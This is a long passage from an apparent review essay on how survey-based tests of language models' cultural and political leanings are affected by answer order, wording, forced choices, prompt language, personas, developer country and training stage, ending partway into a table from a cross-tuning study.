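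Suppose a questionnaire has ten questions, each with a left-wing and a right-wing answer, and the left-wing answer comes first in eight of them. A model that always picks the first option, A, regardless of content gives eight left-wing answers and looks left-wing. If the researcher reverses the options, the same model gives only two left-wing answers and looks right-wing. Across both orders, 50% of its answers are left-wing, which correctly shows no lean. A second model might pick the left-wing answer 90% of the time when it is A and 70% when it is B. Its average is 80%, so it has a real left-wing lean as well as a preference for A.

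The average also creates a problem, because 50% is close to the answers of any evenly divided group. If students split 55 to 45 on these questions and pensioners split 90 to 10, the first model is 5 points from the students and 40 from the pensioners. It seems to share the students' politics, although it has not responded to the content of any question.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found both problems in real models. They gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly questionnaire of the US Census Bureau. They put the options in many different orders, kept the letters in alphabetical order, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each letter. For a question with k options,

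A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the average probability of the letter A over all the orders. A model that responded only to content would score 0. One that always chose A would score 0.5 on a question with two options.

Every model had a substantial bias towards the answer labelled A, and the bias was strongest in the smaller models. People also tend to favour the first option in a list, but the models favoured the letter A even when it was not first.

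Once the researchers averaged over the orders, the base models' answers were almost evenly divided on every question. For example, most people answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months, but the base models gave "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question. But even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, was nearer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

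A model has no sex or health insurance, so census questions are an odd test of its opinions. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with opinion polls, including those that Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues had used. Again, the more evenly a group's answers were divided, the more they resembled the models' answers. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models were closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. These were also the income, political and religious groups whose answers were nearest to an even split. The resemblance can therefore be explained without reference to whose writing the models had learned from.

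This account works only when a model's answers are nearly even after averaging, so it cannot cover a model that gives the same answer in every order. The size of the order effect also depends on the model. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of Phi-3-mini, a small model, by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found an order bias in most of their smaller models but not in the larger ones.

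The order of the questions can also affect a model's answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that earlier answers influence later ones, and that the influence differs between models and even between releases of the same model. Researchers can avoid this effect by asking each question in a separate conversation.

### Forced choices and free answers

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. Respondents rate 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", by choosing one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Of 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick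 an option.

Röttger and colleagues tested ten models without that instruction. A version of Mistral 7B picked an option most often, for 75.8% of the propositions. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked one. In a sample of 100 answers without a valid choice, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% gave arguments for both sides.

The researchers then added pressure, for example by writing that the user would lose their job if the model did not choose. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, while GPT-4 almost never did. Some earlier studies had presented forced answers as a model's true views. A forced answer shows what the model does when a user insists on a choice, but it is weak evidence of a view the model would express without that pressure.

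Rewording had large effects too. Röttger and colleagues tried ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your view" instead of "What is your opinion", on the two models that complied most, GPT-3.5 and Mistral. GPT-3.5's score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in the quiz's own placements for 2020. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5's answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's did on 14. Yet every version placed both models in the left-libertarian quarter of the map.

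For the free-form test, the models had to write something like a blog post that took a clear stance on the proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its essays, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. A change of political outlook would probably have produced some switches in both directions, so a habit of agreeing with multiple-choice statements, or of arguing against them in essays, seems a more likely cause.

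### When the format matters more than the country

Both of those models are now old, and Röttger and colleagues thought later ones might well be more stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell still found large effects in five next-generation models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 survey questions with human answers from 15 countries. In some prompts they reversed the scale, and in others they asked for the text of an option instead of its number.

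On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so a list of the countries nearest to a model could change with the format alone.

#### Adding a neutral option

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. In the original study, the model had to choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o favoured some countries in their test too when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a midpoint for "no preference", the model chose it in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

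The model may still have a leaning. Its neutral answer may be a result of training, and a weak tendency could still matter in a task with no neutral option. But the ranking of countries describes what GPT-4o does when forced to choose, and Khan and colleagues are right that it should not be treated as a general scale of values.

#### Related questions

In another experiment, which concerned the fourth test, they had the models answer Hofstede's survey as people from 65 countries and grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on one or two of the six cultural dimensions predicted the grouping based on all six hardly better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so a model whose answers look American on individualism but not on attitudes to authority is no more inconsistent than people are.

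Khan and colleagues also had models judge 600 pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach changed its preferences significantly on three of the six dimensions. They regard this change of role as trivial, but a coach and a manager could reasonably look for different things in a letter.

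### Answers that match no human group

*Machine Bias* (2025), by Boelaert and colleagues, reports that models' answers show a strong bias and low variance on each topic, and that the bias varies randomly from one topic to the next. On this account, a model might answer like Swedes on one topic and like Nigerians on another without resembling any population overall. If so, critics who accuse models of favouring certain social groups are right to distrust the answers but wrong about the kind of bias involved.

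In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those from 64 countries and territories. The model's answers were closer to those of richer and more Western countries, and wealth was the strongest predictor when the analysis included all five parts of "WEIRD". Entirely random bias should not produce this pattern. However, the even-split problem could contribute to it if people in richer countries also disagree more among themselves.

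The two findings are compatible. Suppose Sweden's and Ethiopia's survey answers are 0.15 apart, and a model's answers are 0.30 from Sweden's and 0.34 from Ethiopia's. The model leans slightly towards Sweden, but Ethiopians' answers would be a much better guide to Swedish opinion than the model's.

Khan and colleagues found such a pattern when they asked models to answer as people from particular countries. The average distance between model and human answers was 6.14 times the average distance between the countries' own answers. When software optimized the prompts for the task, the ratio fell to 1.94. Like the study of 106 models by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, this study compared models with national averages rather than individuals.

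### Matching the average without the spread

A model that answers a survey question the same way every time, as one person with a settled opinion should, cannot also represent a population, because people disagree and their answers vary.

Suppose a fifth of a country's respondents choose each point on a five-point scale, and a model always chooses 3. Both averages are 3, so comparing averages shows a perfect match. But the standard deviation is 1.41 for the country and 0 for the model, and the model never gives the answers that four fifths of the respondents chose.

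Some measures of similarity even give this sameness a higher score than a realistic spread of answers. If 60% of people answer "yes" and 40% "no", a model that always answers "yes" matches a randomly chosen person's answer 60% of the time, while a model that reproduces the 60/40 split matches it only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small open models on World Values Survey answers, as a developer might to raise such a score. The models then answered as individual respondents from 14 countries, with details such as sex, age and education in the prompt. Fine-tuning raised every model's agreement with the real respondents, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

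Fine-tuning also removed most of the variety in the models' answers. The average difference between answers for people from different countries was 37.9 for the real respondents, between 17.5 and 31.2 for the models before fine-tuning, and below 11 afterwards. People used an average of 3.61 different options per question, while the fine-tuned models used between 1.06 and 1.71. On trust in people of another nationality, 53.8% of the human respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time.

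Agreement rose on average but fell for some people. Agreement with one Nigerian profile fell in every model family, in the worst case from 51.5 to 37.6. The study tested only small models and supervised fine-tuning, so the trade-off may be milder in larger models or with other methods. However, the models' answers already varied little before fine-tuning. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) likewise found that models' portraits of different countries were similar and near the middle of the scale.

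#### Variety within social groups

Multiple-choice questions might exaggerate the problem, since they leave little room for variety. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked open-ended questions instead, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. They collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States and had four models from 2023 answer as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability.

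The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. When answering as non-binary people, the models often produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns. Real participants gave more complicated accounts, and one participant used both "he" and "they".

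Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's word choices more random, did not solve this. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, but its answers still varied less than people's on three of the four measures. Random word choice evidently does not reproduce the variation that comes from people's different experiences.

The content of the answers was also inaccurate for some groups, an error that more variety alone would not correct. Wang and colleagues asked other participants to answer as if they belonged to a group they were not in. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the models' descriptions of life with impaired vision were significantly closer to these imitations than to the answers of people with impaired vision.

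### Evidence that some leanings are stable

Moore and colleagues applied versions of all the tests except reordering to more than 8,000 questions on subjects such as euthanasia and women's rights, and gave some of the questions to 165 people. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 when the answers never change and about 0.46 when a yes-or-no answer flips completely. On related questions about controversial US topics, people averaged 0.29 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 averaged 0.19. The large models were also at least as consistent as people across rewordings, and were only somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones.

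This is a good reply to the claim that models are far less stable than people, but the comparison favours the models. The researchers recorded each human answer as a full "yes" or "no", but each model answer as a set of probabilities. Consistency is evidence of an opinion only if the answers also lean towards one side, and a model that put 50% on each option for every question would score a perfect 0 without leaning either way. The same problem affects their finding that base models are more consistent than fine-tuned ones, because base models' answers were so evenly divided in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

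Newer work on rewording supports the same conclusion. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to the 62 Political Compass propositions with answers to reworded versions. With all models pooled, the correlation was 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French. A single model's position on the map could still change substantially, because a shift shared by all the answers doesn't affect the correlation. If a new wording raised a model's agreement with every proposition by the same small amount, the correlation would be 1 but the total score would change.

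Some apparent instability in a model's survey answers may come from bad rewordings of the questions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol rephrased an incomplete survey question without seeing the answer options. All five of its versions asked something the original options could not answer. When the researchers included the options, all five versions were sound.

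Agreement between survey answers and free text is weaker. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found a correlation of 0.58 between political scores from the two formats across seven models, and the scores fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of matched cases. The second figure may overstate the agreement, because some of it is due to chance. If 80% of the scores in each format were left of centre, unrelated scores would fall on the same side 68% of the time. The correlation is better evidence that the two formats are related, but scores in one explain only about a third of the variation in the other.

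*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by David Rozado in which models' political biases kept the same direction on a range of tests. This is evidence that the skew doesn't come from one badly written quiz, although tests that all force a choice could share the same flaw.

### Which claims of resemblance survive

The best-supported claims are about the broad direction of a model's answers. GPT-3.5 and Mistral gave contradictory answers on many propositions, but their positions always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map. Similarly, the lean towards self-expression that Nguyen and Ahmad found in ten models is hard to attribute to one prompt, although the prompt's tone strongly affected individual positions.

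Claims about which country a model most resembles are much weaker, because the gaps between neighbouring countries are often smaller than the effect of changing the question format. This problem affects Atari and colleagues' finding that the United States ranks first, but it matters less for their correlation across many nations, which does not depend on which country ranks first. Such a ranking is credible if it holds when the options are reversed, the question is worded in several ways and a neutral choice is offered. Early findings about which Americans base models resemble are weaker still, because the even-split explanation accounts for much of them.

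Current evidence is against the claim that a model can stand in for a population, even where their average answers match. The model's answers would also need to vary as much as the population's, and both multiple-choice and open-ended studies found that they vary too little.

The stability of a model's answers also varies by topic, which affects how much of the cultural skew is likely to last. Moore and colleagues found that Llama 3 was almost perfectly consistent on women's rights and very inconsistent on euthanasia. Wightman and colleagues suspected that egalitarian answers about gender and gay rights produced much of the skew they found in Europe. If newer models share Llama 3's pattern, the skew that comes from answers about women's rights should be among the most stable, while a cultural resemblance based on topics like euthanasia could disappear when the questions are reworded.

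## How language, persona and open questions change the skew

If a model has absorbed the views of the people who wrote its training text, its answers to questions in Arabic should be closer to those of Arabic speakers. Telling it to answer as a Mexican should also move its answers towards those of Mexicans, and a Chinese company's model should answer more like Chinese people than an American company's model does.

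A model's answers can change and still fail this test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's usual answers are 0.30 from Egypt's on a scale from 0 to 1, and that asking in Arabic moves them by 0.20. The new answers could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50 away from Egypt's. Researchers therefore have to measure both how far the answers move and whether they end up closer to Egypt's. A failure can have several causes. For example, a model trained mostly on English text might reflect the English-speaking writers of that text in every language.

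### Prompt language

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and English. Its answers in Chinese were more interdependent (putting more weight on relationships and the group) and more holistic (paying more attention to context). Its answers in English were more independent and analytic. This difference matches a well-known contrast between Chinese and American participants. The researchers found similar tendencies in ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

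Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that two models and 4 to 12 items per task were too few for a general conclusion. They ran four experiments on eight models, with 30 to 60 items each, and none showed a reliable overall effect of language. Language still affected GPT in two experiments and ERNIE in one. The original items were not public, so Sun and Wang wrote their own. In one experiment, they also told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could have hidden an effect of language. Prompt language may well affect some models on some tasks, but the effect does not seem to be general.

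Wedgwood and colleagues measured whether such shifts bring models' answers closer to those of people interviewed in the same language. Asking their 101 survey questions in a language other than English moved the four models' answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers became 0.012 closer to the human answers than they were in English. The other three models' answers moved slightly further away, by 0.005 for GPT-5.4, 0.010 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.034 for Qwen3-235B.

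*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) found a similar mismatch in moral judgements. The study asked gpt-4o-mini how justifiable various acts are, in the languages used for each country's own survey. The answers varied considerably by language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between WEIRD and other countries than people's answers do. For instance, the model condemned cheating on taxes and taking bribes in nearly every language, while people's views differ more. On political violence, however, the model's answers varied more between countries than people's did.

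Some of this convergence comes from the method. The model had one set of answers per language, so Spain and Mexico would get nearly the same profile whatever their citizens think. The method cannot explain why the answers on bribery were nearly uniform across languages. The study tested only one small and fairly old model.

#### Political neutrality in 16 languages

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) measured a different effect of language, using 11 models and 14 political topics. For each topic and language, they had each model write passages in favour, passages against and passages meant to be neutral. They then measured where the neutral passages fell on a line between the two sides. For example, a model's neutral text on gender might be closer to its case in favour in one language and closer to its case against in another.

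Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in these positions, and the choice of model for only 12%. However, 88% of all the variation came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language, so language explained only about 7% of the total. No language leaned the same way on every topic.

The pattern was similar across models. The average of ten models predicted the results of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the pattern with data on cultural values and with a classification of civilizations, and neither matched it better than chance. These comparisons therefore don't support the explanation that the models had all learned the politics of each language's speakers. The shared pattern could come partly from the translations, since all the models received the same translated phrases.

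### Assigned nationality

Naming a country is a more direct cue than using its language. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three ways of naming the country, across 13 combinations of language and country. The prompt could state that the user came from the country, tell the model to answer as a person from there, or ask it to predict how such a person would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the models to the human answers, compared with the same questions in plain English. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

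| | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The prediction prompt worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three country prompts had almost the same effect. It narrowed the gap for GPT-5.4 by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's result was slightly better, but it gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions. Much of the change in the models' answers did not bring them closer to people's. Claude's answers, for example, shifted by 0.209 with the prediction prompt but ended up only 0.019 closer.

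The improvement was largest on religion, gender roles and work, and smallest on democracy and trust in institutions. For three of the four models, prediction helped most with Jordan. A model could learn from English-language writing about Jordan that Jordanians tend to be religious, without having learned much from Jordanian writers. Successful prediction is therefore evidence that a model knows about a population, but only weak evidence that it has taken on that population's views.

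*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* found a similar shortfall on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, usually falls in the Catholic European part of the map. When the prompt asked for the average person from a particular country, the model's position moved towards that country's, but not far enough.

The researchers then replaced the country's name with values. They turned real respondents' answers to the questions behind the map into short self-descriptions, and had models answer other survey questions using these personas. Averaged over many personas, the errors were lower for most model-country combinations, with the largest improvements in countries such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the descriptions made only a modest difference.

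This method has an obvious advantage because the descriptions contain real survey data from the target country. It still shows that the models can produce answers far from their Western default. But they lack a reliable link between a country's name and the values of the people who live there.

### The developer's country

Most early evidence of a Western skew came from American models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten American and ten Chinese models with people from both countries. It used a 36-item questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. Its similarity measure compared which items each respondent rated relatively high or low, so a habit of rating everything high did not affect it.

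All 20 models were closer to Americans than to Chinese people on the moral questionnaire. Five models refused some of the World Values Survey questions, and the other 15 were again closer to Americans. On those questions, similarity to Americans exceeded similarity to Chinese people by 0.30 on average, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Using a population's language raised a model's similarity to it by about 0.04, and so did assigning the model that nationality.

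Much of the result comes from a few topics. Like Americans, the models rated care for others very highly, and they rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did. The moral questionnaire does not separate the two countries cleanly, since even the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants, but every model leaned much more strongly toward the Americans.

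#### Evidence of national differences

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They had two American and two Chinese models agree or disagree with 281 statements from a debate website and scored the answers on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. For example, the American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. The researchers interpret that disagreement as greater acceptance of hierarchy. On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as people in the two countries. Changing the prompt language had little effect.

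However, this comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models had answered differently, so it shows the direction of their disagreements but not how much they agreed. Suppose Americans average 20 on some scale and Chinese people 80, while American models average 25 and Chinese models 35. The Chinese models differ from the American ones in the expected direction, but they are much closer to Americans than to Chinese people. So the results of Negru and colleagues and of Haslett and colleagues could both be right.

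Other reports of national differences leave the same possibility open. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models prioritised values such as autonomy and Chinese models prioritised values such as harmony. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes a study in which models from Arabic-speaking countries often favoured figures associated with free-market economics but differed from Western models on social issues.

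#### Three models and one question about God

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested Gemma3-12B from the United States, Bielik-11B from Poland and Qwen3-4B from China. Each model answered as 63 kinds of people from the United States, China and Slovakia, which stood in for Poland because the survey had no recent Polish data. None of the models was closest to its home population. Qwen's distance from Chinese respondents was 0.436, the largest in the study. About half of the Chinese respondents said that God was not at all important in their lives, but Qwen usually gave moderate to high ratings even when it answered as a Chinese person.

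That is a striking failure, but the study used only this one question, and Qwen was about a third the size of the other two models. The result may reflect a small model's limited ability to play a role more than the values of Chinese models in general.

#### What the developer's country stands for

The developer's country is also a poor guide to whose writing a model learned from. Haslett and colleagues note that companies rarely reveal their training data, that about half the text on the web is in English, and that developers can train a model on the output of another company's model. A Chinese model may therefore have learned largely from American sources.

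*Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) reports that a version of Llama 3, an American model, showed a strong affinity with Chinese values after additional Chinese training. This is a single small model, but the result suggests that the content of the training matters more than where the company is based.

According to *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026), Chinese models generally did better than American ones on questions about Chinese history, literature and poetry. But a model can know a culture's poetry well and still answer moral questions more like an American would.

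### Questions that leave the country open

Some factual questions, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", have different answers in different countries, so a model's reply shows which country's answer it defaults to. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a benchmark built from 44 such questions that covers 12 languages and 49 countries or territories. The paper tests 32 models on the questions without naming a place.

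Their measure of American bias has to allow for coincidences. A model that answers "21" when asked in Indonesian for the legal drinking age may be giving the American answer or the Indonesian one, since they are the same. For each language, the measure is therefore

US bias = share of replies that include the US answer − share expected from the language's own countries

On average across the 11 languages other than English, the models' replies included the US answer 50% of the time, compared with an expected 26%, a bias of 0.24. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

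Models replaced the local answer outright in only 6.5% of replies. More often, in 17.5%, they gave the correct local answer and added the American one. For example, one reply in Korean listed the dialling codes of Korea, the United States and Japan. The formula penalizes such lists heavily, so a model that always listed the answers for many countries, including the United States, would have a bias of 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 even if it treated every country equally.

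Instruction tuning increased the American bias relative to the base models, and the increase correlated at 0.95 with the increase in the number of answers per question. Longer lists therefore seem to account for much of the change. But list length alone doesn't explain why the models kept adding the United States rather than other countries, such as Canada or India.

LocQA also shows a skew among countries that share a language. Replies in Spanish favoured Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras and Bolivia, and replies in French favoured France over Haiti and Mali. Answers from countries with more speakers generally appeared more often, though a tenfold difference in population made only a modest difference. Instruction tuning tended to reduce this skew, again probably because longer lists have room for more countries.

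The American default was strong on questions about government and language, but weak on leisure and culture, where the bias was only 0.07. A benchmark with only cultural questions might therefore produce different results.

### Japan as a hard case

For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 open questions about culture, such as what values shape family life or what traditional dances exist, and translated them into 24 languages. They prompted the model to choose a place itself and answer briefly. A second model then identified the countries in each reply, with 98% accuracy in a manual check.

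On average, there were 66 references to countries where the prompt language is official per 100 replies. The figure was 83 for Assamese and 31 for English. The prompt language therefore strongly influences which country a reply is about, though it has only a weak influence on whose values a model expresses.

Once the researchers set those countries aside, Japan and the United States dominated. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, the eight models named Japan 10,368 times and the United States 8,782 times. Averaged over languages, Japan came up almost four times as often as France and six times as often as Germany. Even in English, the models named Japan more often than the United States (2,893 times versus 2,028).

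The paper's title overstates how general the preference for Japan is. Outside each country's own language, five models named Japan more often than the United States, Gemini 2.5 Flash named them equally often, and GPT-4o-mini and Command R named the United States more often. Japan led in 11 of the 22 languages, including Chinese, Russian and Spanish, and the United States led in the other 11, including Korean, Persian and Swahili. By subject, the United States led on geography and the economy, while Japan ranked third or fourth on politics and history.

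Models' preference for Japan still doesn't fit a simple Western skew, which would lead them to choose Western countries when the language doesn't suggest another. Japan is educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, but not Western. Its wealth could help explain why models choose it more often than Nigeria, but not why they choose it so much more often than France or Germany.

The account could still hold if the countries a model writes about are treated separately from the people it resembles. A model can describe a Japanese tea ceremony without reflecting Japanese values. Western writers may often use Japan as an example of a distinctive culture, in which case its popularity would reflect their interests rather than those of Japanese writers. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not test this.

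The comparison of training stages, which was done only in English, makes it less likely that pretraining text is the whole explanation. Base models spread their references more evenly across countries than instruction-tuned versions, which concentrated more on Japan and the United States. For the OLMo models, whose intermediate versions are published, the largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, and later training did little to reverse it.

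In OLMo-2-32B, a score for how evenly the model named countries fell from 0.77 to 0.65 with supervised fine-tuning and then recovered to 0.71. A score of 1 would mean it named every country equally often. Over the same stages, the number of different countries or regions it named rose from 88 to 151 and then 161. The fine-tuned model named more places than the base model, but a few of them made up a larger share of its answers.

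A preference for Japan could therefore come from a fairly small set of example answers, whoever wrote them. Researchers could test this by counting how often each country appears in a model's fine-tuning examples, removing some of the examples about Japan and repeating the fine-tuning. If the preference disappeared, the cause would be the choice of examples, and the nationality of the people who wrote the much larger pretraining text would matter less.

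## Which stage of training produces the resemblance

Mostly different people influence a language model at each stage of its training. For instance, the people who wrote the pretraining text may have had little influence on the example answers behind the OLMo models' preference for Japan.

### The people a model could take after

There are four main candidates:

- *Authors of pretraining text*, such as web pages and books
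- *Writers of example answers* for supervised fine-tuning
- *Raters*, whose judgements guide preference optimization
- *The developer*, who decides what character the model should have, for example whether it takes sides on abortion, and chooses the examples and instructs the raters accordingly

The people who wrote the pretraining text far outnumber everyone else on this list. A bias learned from their text could be common among people who write, while one learned from raters might reflect only the habits of a small group.

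Another language model often writes or rates the answers used in training, in place of people. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on two popular sets of example answers, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat contains real users' questions and GPT-3.5's answers, while a model generated the material in Alpaca. Any human influence on the answers in either set came through the model that wrote them.

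A training stage can also reveal a bias without creating it. If a bias appears only after fine-tuning, the example answers may have introduced it, or it may have been present but hard to detect in the base model, since base models do not reliably answer questions.

### More bias after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. One test was for the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes that leads to inconsistent choices. In one version of the test problem, the choice is between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The other version multiplies both probabilities by four, so the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Someone who maximizes expected utility would choose the same amount in both versions, but many people choose the $4,000 gamble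 in the first and the certain $3,000 in the second.

They also tested belief bias by comparing arguments about real things with arguments about invented ones. Each score below is the difference between two shares of answers, and a positive score means a bias in the same direction as people's.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
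| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score was higher after tuning. The results were more mixed for the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior third product makes people favour the product it most resembles. When the decoy resembled the more expensive product, Flan-T5 scored −0.18, mainly because it had already chosen that product nearly every time without the decoy.

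The base models' low bias scores are hard to interpret. The researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers for these models, but had the tuned models write their answers out. In the decoy test, GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, whatever the options were, and a model that ignores the content of a problem cannot be biased by it. Among the GPT models, belief bias rose with accuracy on the arguments, which also suggests that a model needs some competence before it can show the bias.

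One result suggests that a bias existed before tuning. When the researchers put a few unrelated questions and answers in the prompt to show the format, the base version of Mistral scored 0.31 for the certainty effect, up from 0.03 and about the same as the tuned version without examples. The other base models still scored low, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the whole difference between base and tuned models. Itzhak and colleagues left the origin of the biases open and noted that the tuned models had learned from very different sets of examples.

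### The cross-tuning experiment

Three of the same researchers returned to the question in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They swapped the example answers between two base models, a method they call cross-tuning, to see whether the biases depended on the examples or on the base model.

The study used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose training data are public. The original fine-tuned versions of these models also had opposite biases on some tests. On valid arguments, for example, belief bias was −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for Flan-T5. OLMo was fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between a user and an assistant, and Flan-T5 was fine-tuned on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks with short questions and answers.

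The researchers fine-tuned each base model on each set of examples three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the examples and some starting values. They measured 32 biases in each of the 12 resulting models: the 30 in the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, plus the certainty effect and belief bias.

#### The effect of the random seed

Chance affected the scores considerably. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 had status quo scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, although they had the same base model and training examples. Averaging over the random seeds reduced this variation, and the averages correlated with the scores of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations are moderate, so a study that tests a single fine-tuned model may partly be measuring random variation from training.

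#### Grouping the models

To compare whole patterns of bias, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They grouped the points by base model and then by example set, and measured how well each grouping fitted. One measure was the silhouette score. For a single model it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the model's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The score for a grouping is the average over all models. It is 1 if the groups are perfectly tight and far apart, and about 0 if models are no closer to their own group than to the other.

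| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By example answers | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Only the grouping by base model fitted significantly better than chance. When the researchers used a separate score for each scenario, both groupings beat chance, but the grouping by base model fitted better (0.066 against 0.034). An algorithm that split the models into two groups without information about their training history reproduced the division by base model with two exceptions. The paper concludes that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that fine-tuning only adjusts them.

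### How far the cross-tuning result goes

The clusters are weak, since models with different base models were only about 12% further apart than models with the same one. This supports the claim that the choice of base model mattered more than the choice between these two sets of examples, but it does not show that the base model fully determines a model's biases.

The individual scores vary in what they follow. These are averages over the three seeds:

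| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
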